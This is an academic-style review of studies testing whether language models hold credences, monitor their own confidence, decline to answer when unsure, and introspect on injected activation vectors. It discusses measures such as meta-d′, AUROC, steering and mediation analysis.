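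The study also bears on whose beliefs these are. Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about 30 cases in each area. For each case they sampled five separate pieces of reasoning, or branches, and five separate probability estimates from each branch. Typically about half of the variation among the estimates for a case depended on which branch they came from. Estimates from one branch still helped to predict estimates from another, though usually less well than estimates from the same branch did. So the credences belong partly to the trained model, which all the branches share, and partly to the instance that has done a particular piece of reasoning. This doesn't fit very well with either the view that only the model has beliefs or the view that every conversation has an unrelated believer.

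This is the best evidence so far that capable models have something like credences, but it doesn't show that truth governs them. Smolin and Wilder fitted z to the models' answers without using the correct ones, so a model that suspected every player called Jamie, and voted and bet accordingly, would score very well. They did compare the models' decisions with the actual outcomes, and found that for capable models z captured nearly all the information about the outcome that the decisions contained. This shows that z is a good summary of what the model has to go on, which may be right or wrong. The models also received no new evidence after answering, so the experiment could not test whether their credences would change when they should.

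Each decision was also a single choice about a yes-or-no question. Smolin and Wilder themselves remark that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the models believe anything. Hernandez Flowerman, for instance, could do so. But the sceptic would then have to explain why attributing beliefs to the models predicts so much of what they do, and Quattrociocchi's flat statement that models cannot form beliefs does not explain this.

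### The same question asked again

Kelly and colleagues at Google examined the instability that troubled Goldstein and Levinstein. Their test has 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts are grouped into 136 families, each with an original and three variants that change names, order or layout but require the same ability. Each of 18 models answered every prompt six times without tools. The five best got 96 to 98% right on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then estimated how often a model would get all 16 tries right if it answered each prompt in a family four times. By this measure the same five models averaged 85.8%, and the weakest of the 18 scored 18.6%.

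Some of the fall is arithmetic, since a model that was right 97% of the time, with errors scattered at random, would get 16 in a row right only about 61% of the time. The leading models did much better because their errors cluster on particular prompts. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model got wrong on every attempt, and the rest from prompts that it sometimes got right.

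A model that gives the same wrong answer six times behaves much like someone with a false belief. A model that alternates between answers may have no settled view, or it may be uncertain. Because its tokens are sampled at random, a model with a credence of 0.7 can give different answers on different occasions, whereas a person with that credence would usually keep giving the answer they thought more likely. Smolin and Wilder's method allows for this randomness by treating each answer as a noisy reading of z.

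Most of the errors also had little to do with the kind of beliefs philosophers discuss. Kelly and colleagues used another model to sort the wrong answers, and it classed 73% of them as errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging where something was. On families that contained only text, the nine best models scored 83 to 97% on the strict measure. There is no comparable human score, because people tried only the original prompts, once each, and were right 90.8% of the time on those in the final test. The instability objection is therefore now much weaker against the best models on easy questions in text. However, none of these prompts included a user who disagreed with the answer, which would be a harder test of stability.

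A smaller group of errors, 8% of the wrong answers, is more revealing. In these, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle when the prompt had changed a crucial detail, or it went along with a false premise. It followed what usually comes after such words rather than what the prompt contained, which is what we would expect if Shanahan's description still held for part of what these systems do. The models also failed 132 times on simple procedures with text, and most of these failures came from the smallest models. In 42 of them, the model worked out the correct result step by step and then wrote a different final answer.

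## Confidence as a signal of one's own errors

A model can have credences and still fail to detect when one of its answers is probably wrong. Nobody can recheck all their beliefs, so correcting one's own errors requires some sign of which beliefs to doubt. Confidence can be that sign if it tends to be lower for wrong answers than for right ones, and if low confidence changes what the model does next.

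In 1990, the psychologists Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens described metacognition as an exchange between two levels. The object level does the thinking, such as recalling when the Suez Canal opened. The meta level holds a simplified picture of that thinking, such as an estimate of how likely the recalled date is to be right. Information passes from the object level to the meta level in monitoring, and the meta level acts on the object level in control, for instance by starting another memory search or ending one. A student revising for an exam judges how well she knows each date, studies the ones she expects to forget, and then judges again.

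Monitoring and control can fail separately. The student may know which dates she is unsure of and study the easy ones anyway, or she may work hard on the wrong dates because she misjudged her memory. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) use the same loop in their review, *Metacognition in LLMs*, but they find that many papers call it "metacognition" whenever a model reflects on its output and revises it. That usage is too loose to be much help here, because a model told to revise may well do so even if nothing marked the first draft as doubtful.

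### Calibration and sensitivity

A system is well calibrated if it is right on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, and likewise at every other level. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) shows how much the two can differ, using a hypothetical person who reports 100% confidence in every right answer and 99% in every wrong one. Her sensitivity is perfect because anyone who knew the pattern could pick out all her errors, but her calibration is very poor, since the answers she gives with 99% confidence are never right.

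A chatbot's confidence can also be perfectly calibrated but useless for finding its errors. Suppose it gets 60 dates out of 100 right and reports 60% confidence in each. Its confidence matches its accuracy, but is the same for the 40 wrong dates as for the 60 right ones.

Researchers often measure calibration with the expected calibration error. They sort answers into bands by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each band, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its band. A common measure of sensitivity is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. If the person who was 99% confident in her errors also got 60 answers out of 100 right, her calibration error would be about 0.40 and her AUROC would be 1. The chatbot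 has a calibration error of 0 and an AUROC of 0.5, which is chance level.

Sensitivity, meaning how well confidence ratings distinguish right answers from wrong ones, matters more for self-correction than calibration does. Bad calibration is easy to repair from outside, since someone who knows that a system says "99%" when it is wrong can interpret the rating accordingly. But if all the answers get the same rating, no reinterpretation can separate the right ones from the wrong ones.

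Researchers can measure a model's confidence from the probabilities it gives to its possible answers, from how often its answers agree when it is asked the same question many times, or by asking it how sure it is. In *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, Steyvers and Peters (2025) call the first two measures implicit and the third explicit. They compare the implicit measures with inferring a rat's confidence from how long it waits for food. They report that confidence read from token probabilities usually tracks accuracy better than the confidence models state when asked.

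### How much of the evidence reaches the confidence rating

Sensitivity depends partly on how good a system is at the task. A model that excels at a task tends to make its few errors on borderline cases, where even a crude confidence signal will catch them. A model may therefore have a higher AUROC because it is better at the task, without being any better at detecting its own errors. Psychologists use signal detection theory to account for this.

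Suppose a model has to say whether a sentence is positive or negative in tone. The theory assumes that each sentence produces some amount of internal evidence, x, which is higher on average for positive sentences. For each kind of sentence, x follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The distance between the centres of the two curves is called d′. The model answers "positive" whenever x is above a cut-off, c. Nobody can observe x directly, but its answers are enough to work out both quantities:

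d′ = z(H) − z(F), and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

H is the share of positive sentences that the model calls positive, F is the share of negative sentences that it calls positive, and z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. If H is 84% and F is 16%, the two positions are about 1 and −1, so d′ is 2.0 and c is 0.

Confidence can come from the same evidence. A "positive" answer is almost certainly right when x is far above the cut-off, but little better than a guess when x is only just above it. An ideal observer would base its confidence on the distance between x and the cut-off, so d′ determines how well its confidence could separate right answers from wrong ones. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the model's confidence ratings.

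Suppose the model's meta-d′ is 1.4. Its answers are as accurate as those of an observer who is right 84% of the time, but its confidence is only as informative as that of an ideal observer who is right 76% of the time. The ratio of meta-d′ to d′ is 1.4/2.0, or 0.7, so the confidence ratings reflect only some of the information behind the answers. A ratio of 1 would mean that they reflect all of it. The ratio can exceed 1 if more information arrives between the answer and the rating, as when someone remembers a further clue just after speaking.

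Servajean and Servajean measured this ratio in GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. Each model judged the tone of a sentence, whether a sentence came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. It rated its confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. The first task used 20,000 sentences and the others used 10,000 each, with a new conversation for every sentence. The table gives the ratio, with d′ in brackets.

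| Task | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Mistral-Medium-2508 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative tone | 0.86 (3.24) | 0.69 (3.24) | 0.90 (3.27) |
| Speech or writing | 0.87 (2.31) | 0.65 (2.52) | 0.77 (2.30) |
| Missing "the" | 0.83 (2.84) | 0.71 (1.26) | 0.69 (1.24) |

All nine ratios are well above 0 and reliably below 1, so the models' confidence carried a good deal of information about their errors, but less than it could have. The three models were equally good at the tone task, but DeepSeek's confidence lost much more of the evidence than the other two models' did. DeepSeek's confidence on tone had a higher AUROC than Mistral's on speech and writing because DeepSeek's task was easier. The ratio, which corrects for ability, was lower for DeepSeek, at 0.69 against 0.77.

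The method is hard to extend to open-ended questions such as "When did the Suez Canal open?", which have no pair of alternatives from which to calculate d′. An earlier version of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli 2026) estimated the ratio for such questions, but the estimates were later withdrawn because the procedure forced them close to 1. A measure suited to open-ended questions changed the ranking of the four models, and Mistral fell from first to third.

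### Caution when errors are costly

Servajean and Servajean then tested control by repeating the three tasks with prompts saying that one of the two answers carried a high risk, and checking whether the model needed more evidence before giving that answer.

GPT-5 moved its cut-off in the right direction in every task. On speech and writing, the cut-off went from −1.21 when one answer was risky to 1.00 when the other was. Shifts of this size have large effects. With a d′ of 2.3 and a cut-off of 0, a model gives the risky answer in 87% of cases where it is right and 13% where it is wrong. Moving the cut-off to 1 reduces these figures to 56% and 2%. DeepSeek and Mistral mostly moved in the right direction too, but usually by less, and each had one comparison in which the warning made no detectable difference.

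A model could also become "cautious" by switching some of its risky answers at random. That would lower d′, in this example from 2.3 to about 1.6, because it would discard well-supported answers as well as doubtful ones. Servajean and Servajean found no clear change in d′ in 23 of 27 comparisons, which suggests that the models mostly gave up the answers with the weakest support. But three of the four exceptions were GPT-5's, so this inference is less secure for GPT-5, the model that moved most.

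Even so, a model could produce this result by weighing the evidence about the sentence against the stated risk, without representing its own answer as something that might be wrong. Carruthers made a similar objection about Hampton's monkeys. Servajean and Servajean leave open whether the models genuinely monitor themselves.

### Declining to answer

Hampton's monkeys could decline a memory test, and Kumaran, Daw and colleagues gave language models a similar choice in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026). Their four-phase study covered GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B, with most of the detail on GPT-4o.

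In Phase 1, Kumaran and colleagues required the models to answer 1,000 hard factual questions, each with four options. One question was who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, and the options were Linus Pauling, Michael Sugeno, Kazuo Tanaka and Golden Gate. The models replied with a single digit, without writing out any reasoning. GPT-4o got 63.7% right. Its confidence was measured as the probability it gave to the digit it chose. Because the raw probabilities were too extreme, they were adjusted with a correction fitted on 1,000 other questions. In a separate query, each model was shown its own answer and rated how likely it was to be correct on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

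Phase 2 added a fifth option, declining to answer. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct option, though all of them had one. GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest was 69.1%. Its wrong answers fell from 363 to 134, but its right answers also fell from 637 to 300, because it declined many questions that it could have answered correctly. Declining at random would have left its accuracy near 63.7%, so GPT-4o was somewhat more likely to decline when it would have been wrong.

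To see what governed these choices, Kumaran and colleagues fitted the formula

P(decline) = σ(β₀ + β₁ · confidence + β₂ · difficulty),

using the confidence from Phase 1, before declining was possible. Difficulty was the share of 20 runs, with the options shuffled, in which GPT-4o got the question right. The implicit threshold is the confidence at which the model is equally likely to answer or decline, and they put it at about 77%. The figure is sensitive to the choice of formula. The coefficients they published for confidence alone, 2.746 and −4.871, put the threshold at 56%. The change from declining to answering was also gradual, with ten more points of confidence lowering the chance of declining by about 12 points.

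Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4o was reacting to something simpler, such as a question's topic and wording or how closely Wikipedia articles matched it. Confidence had roughly ten times as much effect on whether GPT-4o declined as any of these, or as the question's difficulty. The other three models also declined more often when their confidence was low. A fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, declined only 4% of the questions and was left out of the analysis, so the findings describe models that are willing to decline.

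### Changing confidence from inside

Confidence could predict declining without causing it, so in Phase 3 Kumaran and colleagues intervened on Gemma's activations. They took 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly: 25 on which it strongly favoured an answer over declining and 25 on which it favoured an answer only slightly. They subtracted the second group's average activations from the first group's to get a "high-confidence" vector, then added this vector or its opposite to Gemma's activations on 500 new questions. Gemma declined 66.5% of these questions under the strongest push towards low confidence, 7.0% under the strongest push towards high confidence, and about 28% without intervention. Its accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7% as it answered more.

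The vector might have worked by changing Gemma's confidence in its answers or by changing how much confidence it needed before answering. Mediation analysis tries to divide an effect between such routes. It estimates how much the intervention changes each intermediate quantity, estimates how much that quantity changes the outcome, and multiplies the two. For the first route, the intermediate quantity was the shift of probability from declining towards the best of the four answers. One unit of steering raised it by 0.11, and its coefficient for declining was −5.15. The product was about −0.55, or 67.1% of the total effect of −0.82. A change in the rule linking confidence to declining accounted for another 26.2%. (The formula is nonlinear, so the parts need not add up to the whole.)

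The 67.1% is less informative than it looks. Gemma always gave its most probable reply, so it declined exactly when the fifth option had a higher probability than any of the four answers. The first intermediate quantity measures a change in the gap between these probabilities, so it was bound to account for much of the effect, whatever the vector had done to Gemma's assessment of its answers. The experiment does show that an internal state controls whether Gemma declines, which the correlation in Phase 2 could not show. It is less clear whether that state is confidence in an answer or only a readiness to answer.

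In Phase 4, the prompt told the model to decline if it was less than T% confident, with T running from 0 to 100 in steps of ten. GPT-4o declined more as T rose, and its Phase 1 confidence had about as much influence as the instruction. But it was far too cautious: when it was 80% confident, it declined half the time at a threshold of only 46%. DeepSeek came close to following the rule, with the corresponding threshold at about 76%. Gemma hardly responded to the original prompt, so Kumaran and colleagues tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most declining at a threshold of 100%. Gemma's result therefore shows what it can do with a favourable wording, and other wordings may not produce it.

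### Why spoken confidence mattered

The models' stated confidence ratings were poor at separating right answers from wrong ones. GPT-4o's ratings had an AUROC of 0.55 on the test questions, compared with 0.75 for its output probabilities. Yet the ratings helped predict when each of the four models would decline to answer, even after Kumaran and colleagues controlled for the output probabilities. For GPT-4o in Phase 2, the two measures predicted this almost equally well.

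Kumaran and colleagues think that each measure captures only part of a richer internal state. Just before Gemma answered, its activations contained information about both measures, and once these activations were taken into account, neither measure helped appreciably to predict the other. They relate this to a distinction between the strength of the evidence for an answer and a separate evaluation of the answer once it has been given. The ratings may reflect the separate evaluation, since each model gave them while looking at its own earlier answer. This is evidence of a kind of monitoring that goes beyond the output probabilities, but other tests are needed to show whether the model has privileged access to its own states.

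It is less encouraging as evidence that the models regulate their answers for truth. A system that used its signals to avoid error would rely on each one according to how well it tracked error. GPT-4o's decisions to decline to answer followed a nearly uninformative signal about as closely as a fairly informative one. Kumaran and colleagues also trained a probe on Gemma's activations to predict whether its answers were correct. The probe did not help predict when Gemma would decline, beyond what the two confidence measures already predicted. Gemma's choices seem to depend on how confident it is, and not on any further information about whether it is right.

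### Stated penalties and newer models

The four models in the study, including GPT-4o from 2024, are older than the leading models of late 2026. Many newer models reason at length before they answer, which Kumaran and colleagues deliberately kept the tested models from doing. However, Liu and colleagues cite one study in which longer reasoning improved accuracy but made models worse at assessing themselves, and another in which reasoning models were no better than others at predicting their own success.

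There is also evidence against the view that models decline to answer when the stakes are high. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses k points and declining earns 0, answering has a higher expected score than declining only when the chance of being right is above k/(k + 1), or 90% for a penalty of 9 points. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, varied such penalties for several frontier models and found that they almost never declined, even when the penalties were so extreme that the best policy was to decline often. These results do not strictly contradict GPT-5's caution in the experiments of Servajean and Servajean, where a model could always be cautious by giving the other answer. Declining may be harder for models to learn because many tests give no credit for it.

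A high rate of declining can be just as misleading. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of four small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on short factual questions. Under the scoring rule in the prompt, a right answer earned 1, a wrong answer 0, and declining a fixed score t, so a model should answer only if its chance of being right was above t. With t at 0.75, the models declined 20% of the questions on average. Adding an instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that instruction, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have increased it.

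Moon then removed the need for self-assessment by telling the models the probability that their answer was right. They still barely responded to the threshold, scoring 0.04 on a scale where 1 means following the rule and 0 means ignoring it. Part of these small models' problem was therefore control, since perfect monitoring would not have helped them. Larger models do better. Moon cites a test by Kalai and colleagues in which four frontier models declined more often as the threshold rose, although at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 they would have scored higher by declining everything.

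Moon's finding is also relevant to GPT-4o's 56.6% in Phase 2, which may be largely due to a prompt that urged the model to be careful. The questions GPT-4o declined and the way its choices changed with T are better evidence of control. Smolin and Wilder's experiments, which included newer models, also provide evidence of control, because the strongest models' stated probabilities predicted their decisions about patients and games. But those probabilities were about the patient or the player, so a model could use them well without checking whether its own answer was wrong.

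### The comparison with people

People are a useful standard for judging models' confidence, though not a very high one. Steyvers and Peters report that people and language models both tend to be overconfident, and that in one direct comparison their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well. They add that this comparison used AUROC without correcting for differences in accuracy, so it cannot establish that people and models are equally good at judging themselves. Some apparent overconfidence in people may be a sensible strategy, depending on how harmful different kinds of error would be to them.

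Confidence may also have similar sources in people and models. Koriat has proposed that people feel sure of an answer when the candidates that come to mind keep agreeing. Researchers estimate a model's confidence in much the same way, by asking it the same question repeatedly and counting how often its answers agree. But in Koriat's theory the person's own mind registers the agreement, whereas here the researchers do the counting, and the model can't use the count unless something feeds it back.

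Many psychologists think that human confidence involves a second evaluation of the state that produced the answer. Steyvers and Peters suggest that language models may not make this evaluation unless a prompt asks for it. Liu and colleagues report that in one comparison, people adjusted their confidence after a task to reflect how well they had done, but models struggled to do so.

Feedback can make people better calibrated, but Steyvers and Peters know of no evidence that it makes them more sensitive to their errors. Further training can improve both calibration and sensitivity to errors in language models, but the gains carry over only partly to new subjects. Training a model to rate its confidence in one answer also does not make it better at choosing which of two questions it is more likely to get right, or vice versa. A general ability to notice one's errors should help with both tasks,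 so the models may have learned something narrower.

### What the signal is about

In all these experiments, an answer counts as right if it matches the researchers' answer key. Confidence that predicts a match may track whether the answer is true, whether a grader would accept it, or how familiar the subject is. These are usually correlated, so a high AUROC alone doesn't show which one the confidence tracks.

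Kumaran and colleagues' Phase 4 prompt asks for the probability that the answer "will be judged correct by an oracle model". The oracle knows all the correct answers, so it accepts an answer exactly when the answer is true. In the task about a sentence's tone, human labels determined the correct answers, so the right answer is close to what a person would say. Whether someone deleted a "the" is a matter of fact, and GPT-5's ratio of 0.83 on that task shows that its confidence can track something other than opinion. But its confidence could be tracking how familiar the text is, since a sentence with a missing word is also an unusual string of text.

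An experiment could separate truth from acceptance by using a grader known to be wrong. Suppose a chatbot learns that the grader's answer key gives 1859 for the opening of the Suez Canal. It should give 1869 a high chance of being true and a low chance of earning the mark. If it could look up the date before answering, whether it did so would show which probability it was acting on. A system that tracked only acceptance would have no reason to check a false answer it expected to pass.

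Familiarity is the more serious rival explanation, because researchers can find it inside models and use it to change their behaviour. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, found a direction in the activations of Gemma-4-12B that reflects how familiar a person or thing is. Steering along it raised refusals about well-known entities from 24% to 100% and lowered refusals about unknown ones from 73% to zero. The high-confidence vector had a similar effect on Gemma 3, so a large effect on how often a model declines to answer does not show that a vector represents confidence that an answer is true.

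Recognizing something is also a poor guide to knowing facts about it. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) finds that, among Polish language models, even one with 1.5 billion parameters separates famous names from invented ones almost perfectly in its activations. Familiarity did not match factual reliability across model sizes, and the models almost never declined to answer questions about the invented names.

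The errors that matter most for self-correction may be those that are hard to detect because they rest on familiar associations. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, distinguish false answers based on associations learned in training from false answers with no such basis. Those with no such basis produced distinctive activations in the models and were easy to detect. False answers based on learned associations produced activations much like those of correct recall, and standard detection methods failed on them. For example, 1859 is strongly associated with the Suez Canal, so a model that wrongly gives it as the opening date may show no internal sign of the error.

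To separate the effects of familiarity and truth, researchers need statements in which the two do not go together. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) uses statements from well-known fiction and statements about newly invented things. Neither kind has a real-world truth value, so if a model treats them differently, familiarity is a likely reason. A fuller test would add popular misconceptions and obscure truths. A model should be more confident in the misconceptions if its confidence follows familiarity, and in the obscure truths if it follows truth.

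That test would be unfair if the model had encountered only the misconception. A person who has only ever read that the canal opened in 1859 will be sure of it too, however much she cares about the truth. The test should therefore use falsehoods that the model has the information to refute. A chatbot that also knows when the digging began and how long it took has reason to doubt the 1859 opening, and its confidence should fall once it has put those facts together.

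## Whether models observe their own states

A teacher who reads an exam paper can often predict which questions a pupil will get wrong, because some questions are harder than others. The pupil may also sense that she guessed one of the dates. A language model's confidence could likewise depend only on the question, since questions about obscure awards are harder than questions about capital cities, or it could depend on the model's own workings. Either kind of confidence could help a model find its errors, but only the second would involve observing itself.

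Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The first is privileged access, which means that a model's report about itself must depend on internal states that nobody could work out from the input alone. The second is second-order computation, which means that the report must come from a state about another of the model's states. If a model is asked when the Suez Canal opened, its state representing the date is first-order, and a state representing that date as a guess is second-order.

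Privileged access is not enough for a model to count as observing its own states, because everything a language model writes depends on its activations. A model uses its activations to classify a film review as negative, but that doesn't mean it has observed its own representation of the review. Singh and colleagues also imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the length of a vector passes a threshold. The rule could be very reliable without monitoring anything as a state of the model. They contrast these cases with programming languages that let a program obtain a description of the values in its memory and act on that description, as well as use the values themselves.

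These conditions fit theories in which people know their own minds through an inner sense or through thoughts about their thoughts. In other theories, people infer their own beliefs much as they infer other people's, and a model could do that more easily. Singh and colleagues accept this, and they do not say that the researchers they criticise claimed to have shown the strong kind.

### Labels taken from a model's own activations

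Li Ji-An and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models can monitor their activations. They adapted neurofeedback, in which people see a readout of their own brain activity and learn to control it. As Singh and colleagues describe the design, the experimenters used short first-person sentences, some describing a moral wrong, such as "I told my baby I hated her when she cried". They recorded the model's activations for each sentence, measured how far they lay along a chosen direction, and used this measurement to divide the sentences into two groups. They then showed the model sentences labelled by group and asked it to label new ones, which it did with accuracy well above chance.

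The direction came from one of two sources. The first was a probe trained to detect moral wrongs. Its labels mostly match whether a sentence describes a wrong, so a model could learn them from the examples by reading the sentences. To test this, Singh and colleagues trained a probe on randomly shuffled moral labels. The new direction still gave every sentence a label computed from the model's activations, but the label no longer followed the sentence's meaning. Accuracy fell almost to the level of always choosing the more common label.

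The second source was principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most. Here Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the vectors that a model looks up for each token before any layer has processed them, which contain only the input. The classifier predicted the labels at least as well as the model did.

A few hundred examples are too few to identify an arbitrary direction in a space with thousands of dimensions, so even a model with perfect access to its activations could do badly on the shuffled test. Singh and colleagues therefore ran another version on a Qwen model that accepts much longer prompts, with room for enough examples, and accuracy with shuffled labels was again low. A model might still have access to its activations that this task does not reveal, but the original results are not evidence of it.

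### Which of two answers is winning

In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could report how strongly each of two conflicting answers figured in its reasoning, which is closer to checking a belief. They gave models a question the models could answer, along with a false claim, such as that according to Encyclopedia Britannica the capital of France is New York. The two answers in this example were "Paris", which the model had learned, and "New York", which came from the prompt.

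To measure this, they took the vector at each layer and each token of the model's reasoning and inserted it into a separate run of the same model, in place of the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the model then wrote about Paris, the vector counted as containing "Paris". The belief dominance of an answer b over a piece of reasoning g is

BD(g, b) = (1 / (|g| · L)) · Σᵢ Σₗ ψ(hᵢₗ, b).

Here |g| is the number of tokens, L the number of layers, and hᵢₗ the vector at token i and layer l. The function ψ is 1 if b appears in any of the texts written from that vector and 0 otherwise. A dominance of 0.4 for Paris means that "Paris" appeared in texts written from 40% of the vectors examined. The difference between the two answers' scores predicted the model's final answer in 90% of cases. "Belief" here means little more than that an answer is mentioned, since a vector that yields "not Paris"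 still counts towards Paris, although such cases were rare.

The researchers then sorted the scores into low, middle and high, showed each model 30 labelled examples, and asked it to label other questions. Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 27B were right 42 to 54% of the time, where guessing would give 33%. In reply, Singh and colleagues trained classifiers on only the initial vectors for two names, such as "France" and "Rome", without the sentence that created the conflict. These classifiers were right 48 to 57% of the time. Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifiers picked up something simple, such as how common the names are. The result shows that a model could reach similar accuracy from the input alone. It doesn't show whether the classifiers or the models are better at the task, because the classifiers learned from about 450 examples and the models from 30.

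Two other tests by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues are harder to explain in this way. In one, each model predicted both models' labels on 356 cases where those labels differed, and each predicted its own more accurately. In the other, the researchers injected a vector for the false answer without changing the text. Gemma's share of "high" ratings for that answer rose from 17% to 47%. Across both models, ratings moved an average of 0.52 of a step in the expected direction, compared with 0.09 when the vector represented something unrelated. The ratings therefore depend partly on what the activations represent. But the researchers concede that ordinary processing could produce the rating from the altered content, without the model having a state that is about another of its states.

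They also tested whether a conflict between the two answers changes what a model does. When the prompt told Llama to defer to the user, it gave the user's false answer in 39% of low-conflict cases and 53% of high-conflict ones. When the prompt told it to trust its own knowledge, it gave the false answer in 11% of low-conflict cases and 7% of high-conflict ones. Self-correction needs an internal sign of conflict that changes behaviour, but in this experiment more conflict went with closer obedience to the instruction, which meant more false answers when Llama was told to defer.

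### Injected concepts

An experimenter who changes a model's activations knows what a correct report of the change would be. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used this to test whether Claude models can observe their own states. He recorded a model's activations as it was about to answer "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activations for other words to get a vector for bread. He then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into it, added the vector to its activations on some trials, and asked whether it detected a thought and what it was about.

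With the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept on about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. It reported the injection before writing anything about bread, so it could not have inferred it from its own words. Injecting the same vectors during unrelated questions whose answer was no did not make it say yes more often. Since the text was the same with and without the injection, the design guarantees privileged access. Lindsey also wanted the report to come from an internal recognition of the state, but acknowledged that he had not shown this directly.

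Another of his tests is closer to catching a mistake. He placed an out-of-place word, such as "bread", in Claude's reply and then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude usually called it an accident. When he had injected the "bread" vector earlier in the conversation, Claude more often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for it. So Claude's answer depended partly on its activations before the word appeared. Such a check could help a model notice a slip, but it compares a word only with what the model was about to say, so a model that was about to say 1859 would stand by that answer whether or not it was correct.

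Singh and colleagues argued that a model could succeed at Lindsey's main task by detecting that something was unusual, without recognizing that someone had changed its activations. They added trials without injections in which the prompt opened with lines such as "You are obsessed with X". Gemma 3 27B reported an injected thought on 11% of the real injections and on 49% of these misleading prompts. That comparison is a little unfair, because the model had no option to attribute the anomaly to the prompt. When they added that option, Llama 3.1 70B performed near chance with one wording. With another, it attributed 40% of the real injections to an injection and 38% to the prompt. It reported an injection on only 17% of the misleading prompts, so under that wording it could distinguish the two somewhat, but not reliably.

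Singh and colleagues point out that even perfect performance at recognising injections would not show whether a model has second-order states. A model might recognise injections by some distinguishing feature rather than by monitoring its states, and a model that does monitor its states might represent them without knowing where they came from. Singh and colleagues also could not test Lindsey's Claude models, because outside researchers have no access to the models' activations.

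### Detecting without identifying

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated Lindsey's experiment on two of the largest open models with 821 concepts. At the best layer for each measure, Qwen3 235B reported an injection on 54% of trials but named the right concept on only 14%. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 75% were "apple". The wrong guesses were not related to the injected concepts, whereas a model with partial access to a concept should have guessed related ones, such as "butter" for "bread".

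The timing of the guesses also suggests that detecting an injection and naming the concept are separate. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply, and right ones came later, after about 43 words for one of the layers. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before the reply began, Qwen detected it about as often, but it mentioned the concept much less for injections at later layers. They conclude that the model detects an anomaly and then guesses what it is, and that it guesses correctly because the injected vector pushes it to talk about the concept. They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's work on people who invent reasons for their choices.

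Some of the detection may not be genuine either. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. At one of the better settings, it claimed 29% of the time to feel that it had hands. Lederman and Mahowald think a real effect remains because, at the better layers, Qwen reported injected thoughts more often than it made these false claims. In a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that a general shift towards answering "yes" explained the whole increase.

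A signal of this kind could prompt a model to check its work, but it would give no hint about which belief to check.

### What happens inside the model

Singh and colleagues asked for evidence about mechanisms and named one study as a first step, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026). That study traced detection in Gemma 3 27B to two groups of internal features. "Gate" features make the model answer no by default. Many "evidence carrier" features each respond to a particular kind of disturbance and together suppress the gates, allowing the model to answer yes. When the researchers returned the gates to their normal activity during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Naming the concept depended mostly on other, later parts of the network.

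The ability appears only after pretraining. The base version of Gemma claimed to detect a thought on about 40% of trials, whether or not there was one. Direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse replies, was the first training stage to produce a real difference in Olmo 3.1 32B. Preference pairs on any one subject produced some of the ability, so it seems to be a by-product of learning from comparisons. Post-training also hides some of it. Removing the direction in Gemma's activations that leads it to refuse requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3%. A model's denial that it notices anything is therefore weak evidence that its activations contain no sign of trouble.

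This mechanism does more than push the model towards "yes". For some pairs of concepts, the model detected the difference between them when it was injected in either direction, which a single "yes" direction cannot explain. But many small detectors that together override a default "no" look like an elaborate version of the threshold rule that Singh and colleagues imagined.

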